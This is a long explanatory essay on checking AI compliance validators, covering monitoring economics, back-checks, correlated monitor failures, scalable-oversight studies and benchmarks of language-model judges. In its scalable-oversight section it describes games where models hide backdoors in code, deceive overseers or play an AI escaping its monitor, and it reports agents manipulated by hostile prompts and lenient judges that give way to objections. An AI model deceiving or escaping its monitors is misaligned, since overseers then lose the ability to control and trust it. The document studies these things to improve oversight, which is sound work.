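Hurwicz's condition is that watching a guard actually makes him behave truthfully. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle looks vulnerable to collusion, because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches him. If guard 1 steals from the treasure and guard 2 covers for him, guard 3 should report guard 2. But guard 1 watches guard 3, so he can overlook guard 3's failings in exchange for silence. Three certifiers who depend on each other's good opinion could reach the same arrangement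 without discussing it.

### Random back-checks

The number of violations a monitor reports is a poor measure of how well it monitors. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economic study of law enforcement, points out that quite different levels of monitoring can produce the same number of detections. For example, a lax monitor that catches 10% of 200 violators reports 20. A strict monitor might deter most of those violators and catch 80% of the remaining 25, which is also 20.

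A back-check is an independent re-examination of a random sample of a monitor's verdicts. Suppose that the operator of a validator gains g from a false report, that a back-check falls on any given verdict with probability q, and that it always exposes a false report, which costs the operator a penalty F. Honest reporting brings no extra gain and no penalty. A false report brings g for certain and costs qF on average. Honesty therefore pays when

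qF ≥ g, or q ≥ g/F.

If the gain from a false report is 10,000 and the penalty is 200,000, the regulator has to re-examine 5% of verdicts. If a back-check exposes only 80% of the false reports it examines, that share rises to 6.25%. The sample must be unpredictable, since an operator who knew which files were in it could lie about the others.

Back-checks make premise 4 much less daunting. A back-checker who samples 5% of 10,000 verdicts re-examines 500. A second who samples 5% of those re-examines 25, and a third, at the same rate, re-examines one or two. Even if the chain never ended, the expected total would be about 526 re-examinations, just over 5% of the original work.

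The penalties, by contrast, grow at each level. An operator who faces a fine of 200,000 would pay a back-checker almost that much to keep quiet. If the back-checker has a 5% chance of being checked, the same formula requires a penalty of at least 4 million to keep him honest. He would then pay nearly 4 million to silence whoever checks him, so that person would have to face a penalty of 80 million.

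Bruno Strulovici, an economist at Northwestern University, proves a general version of this. In his model, each monitor can investigate the previous one, at a cost, and earns a reward for an accusation, which the next monitor may then investigate. The reward for exposing a culprit must be at least as large as the fine the culprit would avoid, or the two will strike a deal. The fine for a made-up accusation must exceed the reward for making it, because an investigation may fail to expose the lie. So each reward has to be larger than the last, and in a long enough chain the rewards exceed any budget. Under these assumptions, Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians.

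He assumes that all the monitors care only about money and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a secret deal. The result doesn't apply if somebody in the chain is honest on principle, or if the monitor and its checker can't find and pay each other. A regulator can try to prevent them from doing so by choosing back-checkers at random and keeping their names secret.

### Test cases with known answers

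One can also check a monitor without re-examining its work. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, David Rahman (2010) imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. Bob can skip the counting if she pays him a fixed wage, and he can invent discrepancies if she pays him a bonus for reporting them. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She then pays Bob only if he reports a discrepancy on those nights and none on the others. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

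If Ann takes money on only 5% of nights, a lazy Bob who always reports that the till is correct gets paid 95% of the time. Rahman deals with this by making the pay for a correct answer inversely proportional to how common that answer is. Suppose Bob needs 1 unit of pay to make up for the effort of counting. Ann then pays about 1.05 units for a correct "no discrepancy" and 20 for a correct "discrepancy". Either guess earns 1 unit on average, while counting earns 2, or 1 after subtracting the effort. Bob does equally well whether he guesses or counts, so slightly higher pay makes counting the better choice.

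A regulator could test a validator by planting a file with a known fault among the real applications and seeing whether the validator finds it. Rahman reports that the American airport security agency tests its inspectors in a similar way, by superimposing images of bombs on their X-ray screens and sending people through with hidden weapons.

Premise 2 does not hold under this method. Ann needs no monitor above her, because the money is hers and she wants to know the truth. She also needs no back-checker, whom Bob could bribe, because she already knows the right answer. Rahman acknowledges that the method fails if someone tells the monitor which cases are tests. If a regulator's employee leaks the list of planted files to the operator, the tests are worthless, so the regulator's staff still have to be honest.

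### Who pays the penalty

The back-check condition assumes that whoever might file a false report wants to avoid the penalty. An AI system owns no money, so a fine takes nothing from it. Its operator keeps the fee, chooses the model, writes its instructions and sets the threshold for raising a flag. So the penalty has to fall on the operator and outweigh the operator's gain. The operator could use back-check results to retrain the model, but will have little reason to unless errors cost it money.

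This only works if the operator can pay. A company with assets of 50,000 cannot lose 200,000, so the regulator would have to check 20% of its verdicts instead of 5%. Alternatively, the regulator could demand a deposit before the validator goes into service.

A regulator often cannot tell a rigged validator from a poor one, so the penalty may have to apply to honest mistakes as well. Suppose that 1% of an honest operator's verdicts are wrong, the regulator back-checks 5% of all verdicts, and the penalty is 200,000 for each error found. The expected penalty is then 100 per verdict. The operator will presumably add this to its price, but it would save 90 per verdict if it could cut its error rate to 0.1%. That is a good reason to penalise mistakes, provided the back-checks are accurate. For standards such as adequate documentation, where competent lawyers disagree, the operator would sometimes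 pay 200,000 for a defensible opinion.

### A last checker that needs no guard

Some enforcement needs no guards. Hurwicz's examples are devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit, and a tribal custom of leaving offenders on an island too far from shore to swim back. Such devices contradict premise 2 because nobody can bribe them.

The equivalent in software is a final checker small enough for people to verify completely. Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, often work this way. A large and possibly unreliable program searches for a proof, and a much smaller program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. A mistake in the search can waste time, but it can't get a false proof accepted. An AI system could likewise search for evidence that a product complies and submit it to a short program that outsiders have read line by line.

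A final checker can enforce only rules that a short program can test. It can confirm that two people approved each face-recognition match, but not that a risk is as low as is reasonable. Even a perfect checker tests only the condition somebody wrote for it, using the evidence it receives. The list comparison in KNOX was simple enough to verify in full, but a language model had written the list. Hurwicz considers mechanical enforcement perhaps the least important solution, and he is probably right about law in general, but it may be the best one available for access logs and file permissions.

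### Rivals and people who answer to others

Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting that ended in arrests. These officials need not have been especially virtuous, because the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

A regulator can create similar motives by paying a bounty to anyone who finds a false pass. Premise 2 then fails, because a bounty hunter doesn't have to be reliable if he produces evidence that others can verify, such as two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex but that the hiring program ranks differently. Competing vendors would have a further reason to look for false passes, since each gains from showing that another's validator is poor.

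A bounty hunter who finds a violation may prefer to sell his silence to the company. If the bounty is 20,000 and exposure would cost the company 200,000, any price in between leaves both of them better off than a report would. The regulator can raise the bounty, but a large bounty attracts false claims that somebody has to sort through. Bounties therefore suit violations that are hard to find and easy to confirm. They also require letting outsiders test the product, which conflicts with the confidentiality that made automated validators attractive to firms.

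Hurwicz puts more hope in people he calls "intervenors", guardians whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who can discipline those below them. He says that well-functioning societies try to choose such people as judges and rulers. An intervenor makes premise 2 false. Where there are none, elections can help, because supervisors whom voters can remove have a reason to keep corrupt officials in line. Hurwicz notes that the voters are also among the people the officials guard. This makes elections another circle, but one much larger than three guards, so its members cannot easily all be bribed.

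Voters can punish only what they notice, though, and few will notice that a validator misses faulty salary data. Accountability of this kind probably has to work through an identifiable official who adopts the verdict and can lose her job over it, and courts and administrative law must be able to force her to explain it. Her approval adds little if she signs off on hundreds of verdicts a day without reading the files. Whether a rule can be enforced also depends partly on whether people want it. Hurwicz mentions Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which he says the authorities never enforced effectively.

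### When two monitors miss the same violations

A regulator might want a second monitor to guard against honest mistakes as well as bribery, hoping it will catch whatever the first overlooks. The second monitor helps less if the two tend to miss the same violations, a problem called correlated failure.

Suppose each monitor misses a share p of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same violation with probability p². In general, the correlation r between their misses is the amount by which the true joint probability exceeds p², divided by its largest possible excess, p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

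probability that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 10%, this works out as follows:

| Correlation r | Violations both monitors miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, adding the second monitor reduces missed violations from 10% to 6.4%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. A regulator would do better with a less accurate second monitor that misses 20% of violations but whose misses are independent of the first one's, because the two together would miss only 2%.

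The figures are based on counting a flag from either monitor. This also raises the false alarm rate, so two independent monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of compliant systems together wrongly flag about 2%.

The value of r is an empirical question, and researchers have measured how far the errors of different language models overlap. Because the formula depends on r, a vendor that reports only the accuracy of each of its two monitors has not given enough information to calculate how well they work together.

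### Weaker overseers in a chain

If AI systems become better than people at judging compliance, or at hiding violations, the monitor may be less capable than the system it watches. AI researchers call the supervision of stronger systems by weaker ones scalable oversight. One proposal is a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. This proposal accepts premise 2 for every model except the weakest, which people trust for some other reason.

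Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play games in which a Guard oversees a Houdini that tries to get past it. From the results, they gave every model two Elo ratings, as used in chess, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

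There were four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player among them who is secretly eliminating the others. Both roles improved with general ability, the villagers faster.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides who is right without seeing the source text. Stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters did not become harder to judge.
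- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a working program and another tries to spot it. The attackers improved faster than the inspectors, but only because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Working flaws by stronger models were no harder to detect.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates and decides who won. Stronger monitors did better, and the strength of the escaping AI made little difference.

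A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. Using more, smaller steps makes each one easier to win but adds more chances to fail. For example, suppose both roles improve at the same rate and a Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal general ability. If the Guard has a 50% chance against the final target in a single step, first overseeing a model halfway to the target raises the chain's success rate to 58%, because each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 56% of the time.

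Engels and colleagues calculated the best chain for each game when the target is 400 points ahead in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. These chains succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's higher rate is only slightly above chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

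These numbers weaken the case for ending the regress with a chain of AI monitors, but they are less reliable than they look. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They say that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink. The strongest model they used, a version of GPT-4o available in early 2025, was only 274 points above the weakest, so the estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the observed range.

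The games also leave out much of what matters in enforcement, including back-checks, penalties and operators with an interest in the result. The models followed instructions to deceive but had no training in it, and most of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. In the code game, the score counted only programs in which the attacker was supposed to hide a flaw, so an inspector could have flagged every program without lowering its score, although a real validator that did this would be useless.

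Engels and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that could escape human control, where one failure might be permanent. An overseer that succeeds 99% of the time in a monthly test has an even chance of failing at least once within 69 months. In most regulation, mistakes are easier to correct. A false pass for the hiring program does harm while it lasts, but the regulator can withdraw it the next year.

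### What changes when the monitor is an AI system

Most of the theory concerns human monitors, and AI monitors are in some ways easier to check. Ann can test Bob only on a few nights, and he may become more careful once he suspects a test. A regulator can give a validator thousands of planted files in an afternoon and restart it after each one so that it doesn't remember the others. If the validator catches all of 300 planted violations, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in practice, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them. A human inspector can also change after passing an exam, for example by running into debt, whereas attestation lets the regulator confirm that the validator in use is the version it tested.

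The planted files have to resemble real ones. If the validator or the operator can tell them apart, the validator's score on the planted files is weak evidence of how reliable its other verdicts are.

An operator who rigs a validator by lowering its standards is also easier to catch than an inspector who sells a single pass. If the change produces 200 false passes and the regulator back-checks a random 5% of verdicts, the chance that the sample includes none of them is less than one in 20,000. But the back-checker must be able to recognise a false pass, and one who uses the same model as the validator may not be able to.

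The main disadvantage of software monitors is that copies have the same faults. A regulator can make a thousand copies of a validator for almost nothing, but they will all tend to miss the same violations. If three certifiers form a circle and all run the same model, a violation that the model consistently misses will get past all three, even if they are all honest. In the formula, r is close to 1, and the second monitor adds almost nothing. Human inspectors also share habits and training, but to a lesser degree.

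Using copies of one validator also changes how the damage is distributed. If one in a hundred human inspectors is corrupt, about 1% of files are affected at any time. If a validator has a 1% chance of containing a fault that firms can exploit, the expected damage may be the same, but most likely nothing happens, and occasionally every firm that learns to exploit the fault can pass at once.

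## Tests of how accurately validators judge compliance

Penalties and back-checks give a validator's operator a reason to be honest, but an honest operator can still run an inaccurate validator. Researchers have measured the accuracy of two main designs: policy-as-code applied to execution traces, and language-model judges that read documents or a chatbot's answers.

### A consent rule for an AI agent

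*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor for AI agents that handle personal data. It covers four GDPR duties. A firm must obtain consent where the law requires it, use data only for purposes it has declared, use no more data than the purpose requires, and stop disclosing a person's data after that person asks for erasure.

Their main example is a shopping assistant that can look up customers, issue refunds and send marketing e-mails. C-Trace records everything that happens as a sequence of events. An event can be a message from the user or the agent, a tool call, a tool's reply, a consent or an erasure. C-Trace labels each event with the kinds of personal data in it, such as an e-mail address or a date of birth, and with the purposes it serves. The consent duty then becomes a condition on the sequence:

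Whenever an event uses personal data for a purpose, either that purpose is on the list of purposes that need no consent, or an earlier event records consent to that purpose.

The list exists because the GDPR lets firms process some data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", such as answering a support request. This shop's list does not include marketing.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and says the assistant can use the e-mail address he just gave to sign him up for marketing, because he agreed to it yesterday. The language model accepts the claim and calls the tool that sends marketing e-mails. C-Trace, which sits between the model and the tools, receives the call first. It labels the call with "e-mail address" and "marketing", searches earlier events for consent to marketing, finds none and blocks the call. The customer's claim doesn't count as consent, because only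 the shop's consent form can create a consent event. C-Trace also logs the verdict for a human reviewer. If a call's only problem is that it contains more data than it needs, C-Trace can remove the extra data and let the call through.

Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents, one each for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. Each agent went through 400 dialogues in which a user tried to make it violate one of the four duties. They produced half of the dialogues with a program that rephrased a few basic requests, and took the opening of the other half from published collections of hostile prompts. The agents all ran on a small model, gpt-4o-mini, with instructions never to refuse, so that the model's own caution would not be counted as the monitor's success. Without a monitor, the agents violated the targeted duty in 1,033 of the 1,600 dialogues.

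Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in text, stopped many of the calls that contained unnecessary data but let through nearly all the marketing sent without consent. It checks one message at a time, and a marketing e-mail looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it. C-Trace stopped all 1,033 violations and raised no false alarms in 400 harmless dialogues.

Kahani and colleagues point out that C-Trace detects every violation "by construction" when the labels are exact. As with the list comparison in KNOX, the perfect score mainly confirms that the program searches correctly. They also wrote the same rules in two other formal languages and got identical verdicts on every trace they compared, which mainly confirms the same thing. A regulator cannot learn from either result whether the labels would be right in a real conversation.

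### Errors in turning text into facts

C-Trace uses simple text patterns to find the addresses and birth dates that customers write in ordinary sentences and the agent copies into its tool calls. To find out how much mistakes would matter, Kahani and colleagues deleted some of the data labels at random and counted the violations that C-Trace then missed. In separate runs, they added wrong labels to harmless dialogues and counted the false alarms. The ranges in the table cover the four agents.

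| Labels deleted or wrongly added | False passes on consent | False passes on unnecessary data | False passes on erasure | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

If the label "e-mail address" is deleted from the marketing call, the call no longer appears to contain personal data, so C-Trace doesn't apply the consent rule and lets the call through. The share of false passes on consent therefore stays fairly close to the share of deleted labels. Wrongly added labels can cause false alarms. For example, if a refund request is wrongly labelled as containing a date of birth, C-Trace reports a breach of the rule against unnecessary data. The bank's agent never triggered a false alarm, presumably because identity checks need most kinds of personal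 data.

C-Trace detected every use of data for an undeclared purpose, no matter how many data labels were missing. But the experiment altered only those labels. C-Trace determines the purpose of a call partly from the shop's policy and partly from the user's request, so in practice it could get purposes wrong too.

With 10% of labels wrong, the worst results are 12% false passes and 16% false alarms. Kahani and colleagues call this rate realistic, but they chose it rather than measuring it on real conversations. Real mistakes would probably also be spread less evenly across customers than random deletions, since a pattern written for American dates might miss every European one. A firm can reduce false passes by blocking any call with uncertain labels, but this will also block more lawful calls. Kahani and colleagues suggest considering this approach for high-risk data.

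The rule is also only one reading of the law. As a check, Kahani and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini the text of the relevant GDPR articles and had it judge 251 of the violations. Its verdicts matched their scoring in 88% of all cases but only 71% of the consent cases. They attribute the gap to real uncertainty about when a message sent through a support channel needs consent. They may be right, but a small language model could also have misread the law, and lawyers would need to review the cases to determine which explanation is correct.

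Even so, the formal design makes errors easier to find. Most people would agree on whether a message contains a date of birth, so a regulator can test the labelling without hiring lawyers. The difficult legal question comes up once, when somebody writes the rule, rather than in every verdict.

### Rules applied to a firm's records

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) applies formal rules to the way a firm runs its AI system. In one case study, a chatbot gives advice in a regulated field and answers 12,000 questions a day. The firm already audited it by hand every quarter, and the automated rules found all eight problems that the manual audit had confirmed.

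One problem was that the firm kept rebuilding the chatbot's collection of reference documents without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%. The program caught the first rebuild by comparing hashes of the collection. A formal rule suits this problem well because checking whether a hash has changed requires no judgment.

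Human oversight was harder to reduce to a rule. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. At this firm, staff read 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and only after it had sent them. The program calculated how many answers staff would have to read to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence, and flagged 50 as far too few.

That verdict depends on what "detect" means. If 5% of the answers are bad, a reader must check 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, which is nine more than the staff read. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points would require reading about 385. The Act doesn't prescribe either calculation, so the engineer who chooses one also decides how much oversight is enough to comply.

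Eight problems are also too few to establish how reliable the rules are. A program that catches only 69% of such problems would still find all eight about one time in twenty. And matching a list of confirmed problems doesn't measure how often the rules raise false alarms, because every problem on the list is real.

### Language models compared with lawyers

AIReg-Bench is the most careful of these tests of how well language models assess compliance documents. Marino and colleagues used a language model to generate 120 excerpts of invented documentation for products with eight uses, including hiring, dismissal and credit scoring. Each excerpt deals with one of five articles of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, logs, human oversight, and accuracy and security. They instructed the model to include a subtle violation in two thirds of the excerpts.

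Six people with legal training, ranging from a law student to qualified lawyers, then judged the documents. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability that the product complies from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

Marino and colleagues measured how closely these experts agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which divides the disagreement among the scores by the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled at random, then subtracts the result from 1. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random scoring gives 0. The experts' alpha was 0.651, so they disagreed about 35% as much as random scores would. Marino and colleagues consider this agreement moderate and too low to support strong conclusions.

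Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. But a regulator that hires lawyers will hire both strict and lenient ones, so the lower figure, which includes both experts, is probably more realistic. On one excerpt about credit scoring, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

Ten language models did the same task. They received the excerpt, a description of the product and the text of the article, but unlike the experts, they couldn't look anything up. Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores using weighted kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. They used the version that squares each error, so missing by two points counts four times as much as missing by one.

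| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median expert | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
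| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored within one point of the median expert on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. A one-point difference can still change the verdict, because Marino and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as compliant and anything lower as non-compliant. If a model gives a 4 where the median expert gave a 3, it wrongly passes the excerpt.

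The model's 0.863 and the lawyers' 0.651 are not directly comparable, so the higher figure does not show that the model is better than the lawyers. The 0.651 measures how well individual experts agree with one another, while the 0.863 measures how well the model agrees with their median score, which largely removes the effect of one eccentric score. A single lawyer would probably also agree better with the median than with a colleague.

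Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They left out one expert at a time and checked whether the model's scores or the missing expert's were closer to those of the other experts. On 60 excerpts scored by three experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three at this task. GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two of them, and the other seven models passed for none.

The direction of a validator's errors may matter more to a regulator than its kappa. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same kappa, but GPT-4o mostly scores too high when it errs, which leads to false passes, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly scores too low, which leads to false alarms. The most lenient model, o3 mini, scored above the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts. A company that can choose its own validator has an obvious reason to choose a lenient one, and it could choose GPT-4o and still report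 a respectable kappa.

Marino and colleagues tried to correct this leniency by instructing GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair". The instruction reduced the average excess in its scores from 0.46 points to 0.13. But kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722, so the model became stricter without getting better at telling good documents from bad ones. When they withheld the text of the law, kappa fell to 0.654. Two models that other researchers had trained on legal material did worse than all ten general models, with kappas of 0.183 and 0.596, though both were relatively small.

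### Small models and the order of the questions

Some organisations can't send confidential files to an outside AI company, so they would need a model that runs on their own machines. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four such models on a laptop as part of GovLLM, a program that monitors chatbots for compliance. The models have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

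The test consists of 49 exchanges with a chatbot, each about privacy, human oversight, manipulation, transparency or resistance to malicious instructions. In one, a patient asks whether he can take ibuprofen with an anticoagulant, and the chatbot wrongly tells him this is safe. For every exchange, the model answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot admits its limits and whether it recommends seeing a professional. Dussert compares the answers with an answer key.

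The best model, phi4-mini, agreed with the answer key on 69.1% of the questions, and the worst, mistral:7b, on 51.5%. Random guessing would give about 50%. These figures are averages over three runs, in each of which Dussert put the same four questions in a different order. Reordering the questions lowered phi4-mini's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%, and gemma3:4b's agreement on transparency from 80% to 55%.

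With ten exchanges and four questions each, a drop of 25 points means ten fewer correct answers out of 40. The order of the questions can't change whether a chatbot has broken a rule, so some of the correct answers in the first run must have been lucky. A stable score doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since mistral:7b had the same agreement in all three runs and it was the lowest each time.

Dussert describes three ways the small models fail. Some answer "compliant" by default, which produces false passes. Some write an explanation that correctly identifies a violation but still return "compliant". The verdicts also depend heavily on the format of the answer. When Dussert offered two options labelled A and B, the models tended to pick A whatever the content.

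A program can fairly easily detect an explanation that contradicts its verdict by looking for phrases such as "does not" or "fails" next to a favourable verdict, though it will also flag harmless phrases such as "no unexplained acronyms". But an explanation that fits the verdict can still be wrong. In a larger set of test results, the explanations of mistral:7b clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time, even though the model did barely better than chance. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have found little to object to.

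When Dussert added five worked examples to the instructions for each criterion, agreement rose by 5 to 12 points for three of the four models but didn't improve overall for the fourth.

GovLLM provides much weaker evidence than AIReg-Bench. Dussert wrote the answer key alone, and no outside expert has checked it. For a single criterion, Dussert puts the margin of error at 15 to 30 points, so the ranking of the models could easily change in a larger test. The measured effect of reordering is somewhat more reliable, because it compares each model with itself on the same exchanges. Dussert calls the program's output "a statistical estimate, not a legal determination", which seems right for models of this size.

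### Newer models and tools already on offer

The models in AIReg-Bench date from 2025 or earlier. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 110 open questions about the AI Act. In one of the harder questions, a contractor runs a region's gas supply using an AI system that it has licensed, adapted and put into service under its own brand. A complete answer must include the duties of both the system's provider and its user, and most of the answers left something out. The questions test knowledge of the law, which a validator needs, but not the ability to find a violation in a product's file.

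GPT-5.5 answered about 89% of the questions completely correctly, but an assessment may depend on many questions. If it depended on ten and the errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would get all ten right only about 31% of the time.

Four companies and a university laboratory also entered assistants they had built for this kind of work. Only two of the five beat GPT-5.5 on the overall score, which also rewards speed, brevity and precise references. On correctness alone, the best of them reached 90.3%, about the same as GPT-5.5. The organiser was regenold, the regulatory consultancy where all three authors work. It invited about 50 participants, so the five that accepted may not be typical of the market.

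A language model graded the answers against checklists written by human experts. A human reviewer checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them, but some of the checklists are debatable. The question with the most failures was whether a system that only organises data or removes duplicates for a sensitive use, such as hiring, counts as high-risk. Under the checklist, only a clear "no" passed, and answers such as "not necessarily" failed. Yet under the Act, a system for such a use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" is defensible. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this failure may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

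In a harder version of the test, the model was asked the question after a long conversation, and the user then objected that its answer might contain made-up information. GPT-5.5 with web search dropped from 89.1% to 84.8%, while an older and weaker model improved from 70.9% to 76.7%. An objection can help when the first answer was poor. But companies object to verdicts they dislike and hardly ever to undeserved passes, so if a validator gives way even occasionally, its errors will shift towards false passes.

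Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, saw a chatbot change its verdict because a user objected. It first classed a product as prohibited, then correctly reclassified it as high-risk after the objection.

The chatbot is one of 12 publicly available tools that Tao and colleagues examined. Eight of the tools are questionnaires, which they filled in for six imaginary systems, including a program that screens CVs. On average, 65% of the sentences in the 48 resulting reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some of this caution is justified, because the law often depends on facts that the tool doesn't have. But the reports often didn't separate this uncertainty from conditions in the law itself, so the user couldn't tell which missing fact would settle the matter.

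Ten of the 12 tools cover the rules on which uses are prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five cover each of the requirements that a high-risk product must meet, such as those on data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. A hiring company that uses a typical tool will learn that its product is high-risk, which it could have read in the Act's list of sensitive uses, but usually not whether its training data are good enough.

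Tao and colleagues don't give an error rate for the tools, because the right legal answer often depends on details that their scenarios leave open. They conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and could give firms a false sense of compliance. When they ran one prompt on two versions of the underlying model, GPT-4o answered incorrectly and GPT-5 answered correctly. An accuracy figure therefore applies to the version tested, and a regulator would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

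### Documents that tell the truth

The language models tested in AIReg-Bench had an advantage over real assessors, because each fictional firm accurately described its own violation. Marino and colleagues had ruled out violations that consisted of "lies or missing details" in the documentation. This is a reasonable way to test legal judgement, but a real firm may well leave its violations out of its documentation.

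The models in AIReg-Bench and GovLLM could not compare what they read with a real product, because no product existed. The rules in *Governance-as-Code* come closer to checking a real product, since a hash of the actual document collection is harder to embellish than a description of it. Marino and colleagues used invented documents because hardly any real ones are public, and they have asked companies to release anonymised versions. Those would make the test more realistic, but someone would still have to inspect the products to check whether the documents are true.

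Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a better verdict. Neither AIReg-Bench nor GovLLM measures how well that would work. Researchers could test it fairly simply by giving writers non-compliant files and access to the validator, letting them revise the wording but not the product, and counting how many files pass after one, ten and fifty attempts.

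C-Trace was tested against users of the agent who tried to cause violations, but their messages did not adapt to what the monitor blocked. The firm poses a different threat because it writes the policy that C-Trace enforces. If the shop added marketing to the purposes that need no consent, C-Trace would pass every marketing e-mail and the log would show no violations. This kind of cheating would be easy to discover, because the shop's policy assigns five tools to three purposes and a lawyer could read it in a few minutes.

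Disagreement among experts is harder to deal with. Three experts gave the credit-scoring excerpt scores of 1, 5 and 5, and the answer key uses the median, 5. A model that gives a 5 gets full marks, while a model that gives a 1 gets the worst possible mark, even though one expert gave the same score. Better models won't solve this problem, because it comes from the answer key.

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by using the planted violations as the answer key. The instructions for each non-compliant excerpt in AIReg-Bench specify the fault it should contain, so researchers can check whether a model finds that fault, whatever overall score it gives. Someone still has to decide whether the fault breaks the Act, but several lawyers could do that together before the test and drop the cases they can't agree on. This would measure more cleanly how often a validator misses a clear violation.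 It would not apply to doubtful cases, which a regulator would still need a person to decide.

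## Tests of AI systems that judge other AI systems

A validator that is accurate on average can still be a poor check on a particular product. Suppose the hiring company uses a language model to find faults in its training data, and the regulator's validator runs on a similar model. The company fixes the faults its model finds, but the validator may well miss the same faults that model missed. The validator might also score documentation higher if a related model wrote it. Researchers have looked for both problems, though mostly with exam questions and pairs of short texts rather than compliance files.

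### How far models make the same mistakes

Two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree on most questions, even if they have no mistakes in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA. They first work out how often two models would agree on multiple-choice questions if each had its actual accuracy but erred independently, spreading its errors evenly over the wrong options. Then they calculate

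CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two models that each get 70% of four-option questions right should agree on 52% of them by chance (49% where both are right and 3% where both pick the same wrong option). If they agree on 76%, CAPA is 0.5. Independent models score 0, and identical, fully confident ones score 1. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two nearly undecided models aren't treated as fully disagreeing when their top choices differ.

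Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble accurate judges. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

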